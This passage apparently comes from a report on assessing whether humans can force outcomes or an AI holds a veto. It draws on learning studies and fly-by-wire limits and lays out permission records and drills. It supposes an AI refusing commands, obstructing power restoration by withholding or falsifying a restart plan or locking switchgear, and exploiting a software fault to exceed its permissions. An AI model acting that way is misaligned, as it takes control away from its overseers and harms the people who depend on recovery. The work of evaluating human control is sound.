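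Some people even do better after using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. These students too took the tests without help, according to the July version of the paper. While studying, they wrote an essay, and those with AI spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. In the Turkish school, by contrast, students could ask for answers to the same kind of problem that came up in the exam.

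These studies therefore don't support a general claim that using AI moves outcomes out of the class "humans can force". An assessor has to test the people, task and AI in question.

### From one person to humans as a group

All these studies measured individuals, whereas H is all humans together. If one doctor can force an outcome, so can H, but H may also be able to force outcomes that one doctor can't. A volunteer who can't add two fractions without AI could ask a friend or use a calculator, but participants in the experiment were asked not to use outside help. Humans may be unable to force "this person solves the problem unaided" even though they can easily force "someone solves the problem".

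Suppose a particular doctor meets a hospital's detection standard only with AI. The class of "the patient gets an examination that meets the standard" then depends on who else can help and how soon:

| Human side | Class |
|---|---|
| This doctor alone, today | AI veto |
| The hospital, which has a colleague who meets the standard without AI | humans can force |
| All hospitals, if the AI fails everywhere today and there are too few such colleagues | AI veto for at least some patients |
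| All hospitals, with a year to retrain doctors | humans can force, if the training works whatever the AI does |

The third row is the hardest to test because when researchers take AI away from one group, everyone else keeps theirs and can help if something goes wrong. A hospital can send one patient to its best doctor, but not every patient. If thousands of hospitals relied on the same supplier, a failure could remove the AI and the spare human capacity at once.

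Training may also be unavailable when it is needed. If doctors who can work without AI retire before they have taught anyone, a year may not be enough. Institutions can guard against this by making people practise. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to overreliance on autopilot by recommending that pilots minimise its use.

### Limits that a pilot cannot override

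Some aircraft are designed to block some of their pilots' commands. In a *fly-by-wire* airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers may run *flight-envelope protection*, software that keeps the aircraft within limits such as a maximum bank angle. This conventional automation follows fixed rules and is not AI, but it raises the question of who holds a veto when a machine refuses a human command.

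In normal operation, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have *hard* limits, which the aircraft won't exceed however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The Boeing 777 has *soft* limits. Its controls get heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it.

| | Aircraft with a soft limit | Aircraft with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot pushes as hard as possible** | exceeds the limit | stays within the limit |
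| **Pilot eases off** | stays within the limit | stays within the limit |

The columns here are two aircraft, not two choices by a machine. The pilot decides whether the aircraft exceeds a soft limit, but can't make it exceed a hard one. An outcome is an AI veto only if the machine has one option that blocks it and another that would allow it. Software that always applies the same rule has just one option, so it has no veto over exceeding the hard limit. If the pilot and the software are the only agents, that outcome is out of reach.

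The designers had a choice, so the veto over the pilot is better seen as theirs. Since designers are human too, humans as a whole could once have forced the outcome by building an aircraft with a soft limit and pushing past it, but they can't change the design in flight. They can still force the outcome in flight if the crew can switch the protection off and has enough time to do so.

The same approach applies to an AI that refuses a command. If it refuses because of a fixed rule that its designers wrote and can remove, the veto belongs to them. If it learned its behaviour in training and the designers can't reliably predict or change that behaviour, it makes more sense to give the AI several options in the table and treat the veto as its own. The deadline also matters, because designers who need a week to remove a refusal can't help an operator who has ten minutes.

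### Records for an assessment

An assessor first lists the outcomes, giving each a deadline and, if chance plays a part, a required success rate. This list defines what the other records need to cover. To classify the outcomes, the assessor also needs to know what the AI can do, what people can do without it and how long that takes.

| Record | What it can support | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
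| **Permissions:** only the AI can carry out a necessary step | AI veto, if the outcome is reachable | humans can force; undetermined |
| **Permissions:** nothing the AI does or omits affects the outcome | humans can force, if people can achieve it | AI veto; undetermined |
| **Fallback procedure:** none of its steps needs the AI | humans can force, if the AI can't obstruct it | nothing until someone tests it |
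| **Time limits:** every human fallback takes longer than the deadline | AI veto, if the AI can meet the deadline | humans can force |
| **Drill without the AI:** people succeed | humans can force, if the AI can't obstruct | out of reach |
| **Drill without the AI:** every human option fails | AI veto, if the outcome occurs with the AI | humans can force; undetermined |
| **Drill with obstruction:** the same human option works against everything the AI can do | humans can force | all other classes |

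The permissions should cover what the AI can read as well as what it can change. In the audit of activity logs, for example, read access to the inspection list would be enough to give the AI a veto. To classify an outcome as "undetermined", an assessor needs evidence that neither side can see or predict the other's choice, and that each could win if it guessed correctly.

An AI may be able to do more than its permissions allow. For example, an AI that is not allowed to lock the switchgear might find a software fault that lets it do so. The second row of the table therefore requires evidence that the AI cannot exceed its permissions, such as a physical disconnection or tests by people who try to get around the limits.

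In a drill with obstruction, a tester can play the AI. The tester might withhold the restart plan, send a wrong one or lock the switchgear while the crews try to restore power. When the crews adapt their response to what they see the tester doing, the drill supports "humans can force" only if they could see the same things in a real emergency.

One successful drill is weak evidence if chance plays a part. Suppose the listed outcome is "power returns within a day with a probability of at least 95%". A crew whose true success rate is only 90% has about a 12% chance of passing all of twenty independent drills. An assessor would have to require 59 straight successes to give any crew below 95% less than a 5% chance of passing. Few grid operators could stage that many blackouts, so they would have to combine full drills with tests of separate steps. Those tests may miss problems that arise only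 when the steps are carried out together.

The records also need dates and names. A drill from five years ago is weak evidence about today's crews if half the participants have since retired, and a new connection between the AI and the switchgear can make even a recent drill out of date.
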